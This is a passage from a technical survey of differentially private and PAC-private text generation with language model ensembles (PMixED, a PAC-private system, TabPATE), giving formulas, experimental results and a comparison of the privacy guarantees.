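At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, this requires about 9,500 teachers for a thousand tokens and 12,500 for a million. Under the ordinary composition rule, a thousand times as many tokens would need about 32 times as many teachers.

Teachers trained on different data still disagree. If the prompt asks for a patient's ID number, each teacher outputs the number of a patient in its own training data, no number gets much support, and the aggregator has to return no answer. This is the right outcome for private data.

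### Mixing each model with a public one

Language models pick tokens at random, and this randomness can provide privacy without added noise. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) uses it in PMixED, a system with no student model. Customers send text to an ensemble of $N$ models, each trained on a separate part of the private data, and get back one token at a time.

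For each token, the system mixes every private model's distribution $p_i$ with that of a public model, $p_0$:

$$\bar p_i=\lambda_i\,p_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,p_0 .$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ is the largest value that keeps the Renyi divergence between the mixture and the public distribution below a limit. A private model whose predictions are close to the public model's keeps nearly all its influence, while one that assigns high probability to an unusual name loses most of it. The system then averages the mixtures and draws a token from the result. Removing one model hardly changes the average, because each model has only a small share and its mixture is close to the public distribution.

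For $N$ models, $T$ tokens and a total Renyi budget $\varepsilon$, the proof limits each mixture's divergence to roughly $N\varepsilon/4T$ when the budget per token is small. The limit therefore rises with the number of models and falls with the number of tokens. To reduce the privacy loss further, the system consults only a small random subset of the models for each token. With 80 models and a 3 per cent chance of choosing each one, it chooses none for about 9 per cent of tokens and uses the public model alone.

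Flemings and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at an epsilon of 8. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The public model scored 38.63, PMixED 31.95, and a model trained on all the data without privacy 25.11, so PMixED kept about half of the improvement from non-private training. Its perplexity was also about a point lower than that of noisy training, even though its guarantee covers all of one model's training data, while the guarantee for noisy training covered a single example.

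PMixED's main drawback is that its privacy budget runs out. The results are for 1,024 tokens, perhaps two pages of text, after which the system must stop answering. Allowing 8,192 tokens raised perplexity by only 1.6. But at epsilons between 2 and 4, PMixED did little better than the public model. A follow-up, *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), screens the queries and calculates the privacy loss from the actual predictions, as data-dependent analysis does for votes.

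### Noise where the models disagree

PMixED restricts every model's output at every token, even when all the models agree. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (September 2026) adds noise only where models disagree. It uses a different definition of privacy, PAC privacy, named after "probably approximately correct" learning.

They started with a pool of 2,064 records, consisting of 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 planted test strings. From it they drew 128 overlapping training sets so that each record was in exactly 64 of them, and trained a version of GPT-2 on each set. One of the 128 models, picked at random, is the real one. The secret is which one it is. For each token, the system takes these steps:

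1. The public GPT-2 selects its 200 most likely tokens.
2. Each of the 128 models votes for one of them. The models either vote for their top choice or sample with shared random numbers, by a rule equivalent to Hot PATE's.
3. The system calculates the noise from the disagreement among the votes, adds it to the real model's vote, and releases the highest-scoring token among those that received at least one vote.
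4. It updates the probability that a perfectly informed observer would now give to each model being the real one. The next round of noise uses these probabilities as weights.

If a weighted fraction $\pi$ of the models votes for tea and the rest for coffee, the noise has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{b}} ,$$

where $b$ is the privacy budget per token. The noise is zero when all the models agree. At the strictest budget tested, $b=2^{-32}$, an even split gives a standard deviation of about 33,000, while the real model's vote counts as 1. The system then picks almost at random between tea and coffee.

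The budget limits the mutual information between the secret and the released text, which measures how much an observer can learn from the text about which model is real. After $T$ tokens, the mutual information is at most $bT$. An attacker who starts with a 50 per cent chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the real model's training set can raise that chance by at most $\sqrt{bT/2}$. For a million tokens at $b=2^{-32}$, $bT$ is 0.00023 and the increase is at most 0.0108, so the attacker is right at most 51.08 per cent of the time.

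The table shows how often the system predicted the next token of unseen articles.

| Model | Top choice | Sampling with shared numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.16% | 25.56% |
| 128 models, noise at $b=2^{-32}$ | 42.44% | 30.57% |
| 128 models, no noise | 42.81% | 30.68% |
| One model trained on all articles | 43.92% | 31.49% |

The private system kept 74 per cent of the gain from training when the models voted for their top choice, and 84 per cent when they sampled. Most of the loss came from training each model on only half the articles. The noise lowered accuracy by less than the margin of error.

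Accuracy also stayed flat from the weakest budget, $2^{-4}$, to the strictest, although the noise grew more than ten-thousandfold. The 128 models agreed completely on about 83 per cent of the tokens, where there is no noise. On 70 per cent of the tokens where they disagreed, no model voted for the correct token, so noise could not lower accuracy. On the remaining 30 per cent, the majority was right only about half the time, and a random pick did nearly as well. Accuracy would not stay flat on a task where the majority is usually right when the models disagree.

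Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also used the probabilities tracked in step 4 to estimate the information in the system's internal record, which limits what the released tokens can reveal. The estimate was about 17 per cent of the budget charged, close to the share of tokens on which the models disagreed. This measurement can mislead if the text is poor. When the system always used top choices, long passages fell into loops, the models agreed on 96 per cent of the tokens, and the privacy loss looked smaller. Sampling with shared numbers made the text about as varied as human writing.

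### A different promise from differential privacy

Differential privacy has to hold for any two neighbouring datasets, wherever the data came from. PAC privacy assumes that the secret is drawn at random from a known list, here 128 training sets, and limits how often an attacker succeeds on average over that draw.

The analysis assumes that the attacker knows all 2,064 records and all 128 models, but not which model is the real one. The guarantee therefore does not cover whether a person's record was in the pool. Each record in the pool helped train 64 models, whose votes determine the candidates and the noise. If all 128 models learn the same fact from the pool, the system releases it exactly.

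The planted strings showed this gap. In ordinary training, no model chose a planted string, even in a separate test that repeated the strings up to 4,096 times. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani therefore forced the 64 models with a given string in their training sets to vote for it. Without noise, an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether the real model was one of the 64. At $b=2^{-16}$, the attacker could do no better than chance, but the system released the string about half the time, whether or not the real model had trained on it.

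Half the votes were for the secret string, so the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 128 against a vote of 1, and the result was the string about half the time. This randomness hides which model is real, but it doesn't keep the string secret. Even if the real model has never seen the string, the other models' votes make it a candidate.

A differential privacy guarantee that covers the secret string rules this out, as Tian and colleagues explain. A model trained without the string has a tiny chance of writing it, and training with the string can raise that chance to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus $\delta$. The PAC-private system blocked strings of unusual characters because those characters never appeared among the public GPT-2's 200 candidates, but this does not protect a secret made of ordinary words.

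### How PMixED compares

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani ran PMixED on the same pool of records, with both systems set so that an attacker could guess membership correctly at most 73.1 per cent of the time. For PMixED this corresponds to an epsilon of about 1. For each system, the table shows how much of its ensemble's improvement over the public model remained once privacy was added. PMixED has two columns because the budget can be converted strictly or generously.

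| Tokens released | PAC-private | PMixED, generous | PMixED, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.4% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 98.1% | 19.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

The 98 per cent is higher than the 74 and 84 per cent above because it leaves out the loss from training each model on half the data. With its best settings for a million tokens, PMixED used only the public model for 85 per cent of the queries under the generous conversion and 98 per cent under the strict one.

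The comparison favours the PAC-private system in some ways. Flemings and colleagues used 80 models and a much larger collection, while this test used at most 32 models because it had so few articles. PMixED also has to meet a stronger guarantee, which hides a model's whole training set in the worst case. The planted strings showed that equal limits on membership guessing don't make the two guarantees equal. Still, PMixED's decline with the number of tokens follows from its formula, and a larger collection would only delay it.

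### Numbers in place of words

Teachers can also predict quantities, such as a house price. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that reads a table of labelled rows in its prompt and predicts the label of a new row without further training. In the paper's tests, an attacker who saw only the model's probabilities identified 9.9 per cent of the private rows in the prompt at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

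TabPATE divides the private rows among $K$ copies of the model, which act as teachers. It then generates new rows, collects noisy labels for them, and puts the labelled rows in the student's prompt. For numeric labels, the aggregator scales the target to the range from 0 to 1 and clips each teacher's prediction to that range. One teacher can then change the average by at most $1/K$, so the aggregator scales the Gaussian noise in proportion to $1/K$.

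A single number is much easier to protect than a distribution over 50,000 tokens, but it still requires considerable noise. With 50 teachers, 100 labelled rows and a delta of 0.00001, an epsilon of 10 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 11 per cent of the number's range. An epsilon of 1 raises this to about 98 per cent, which makes the labels useless.

The made-up rows replace public data. TabPATE can draw them at random from the known range of each column, or use part of the privacy budget to compute noisy statistics about the private columns and draw more realistic rows. Wahdany and colleagues compared both methods with PromptPATE, an earlier system that needs real unlabelled rows from the same source. The errors are averages over eight datasets at an epsilon of 10, scaled so that always predicting the mean scores 1.

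| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.405 |
| PromptPATE, with public rows | 0.605 |
| TabPATE, noisy statistics | 0.759 |
| TabPATE, random rows | 0.806 |

Public rows made a large difference. On one house-price dataset, the error rose from 0.24 without privacy to 0.95 with either version of TabPATE, so the private student had learned almost nothing.

TabPATE did better at classification, where it uses the 2018 vote with its consensus threshold. On five small two-class datasets at an epsilon of 10, its average accuracy was 71.2 per cent, compared with 68.6 for PromptPATE and 76.7 without privacy. At an epsilon of 1, TabPATE fell to 55.6 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while PromptPATE reached 61.3. Membership inference attacks on TabPATE's student did little better than chance at both epsilons.

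### Teachers on real devices

In all of these experiments, the researchers divided existing datasets among simulated teachers and ran the teachers centrally rather than on real devices. Hot PATE's 512 and 10,000 teachers were prompts for one model on a single graphics processor, and the PAC-private system's 128 models also shared one processor.

Hot PATE would adapt to phones most easily. A phone could put its owner's messages in the prompt of a small language model, receive a seed for the shared random numbers, and return one token per query. Generating text jointly across phones would be slow, because every phone would have to answer before any could start on the next token. If the server wrote the text in advance, as in SeqPATE, each phone could label all of it at once. But data differs more between phones than between prompts drawn at random from one dataset, and the shared random numbers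 produce large majorities only when the teachers' distributions are similar.

PMixED and the PAC-private system are less suited to phones. Both run the private models for every token they generate, so the models would have to leave the phones or the phones would have to stay online. The PAC-private system also trains 64 models on each record, so someone would first have to collect the records in one place.
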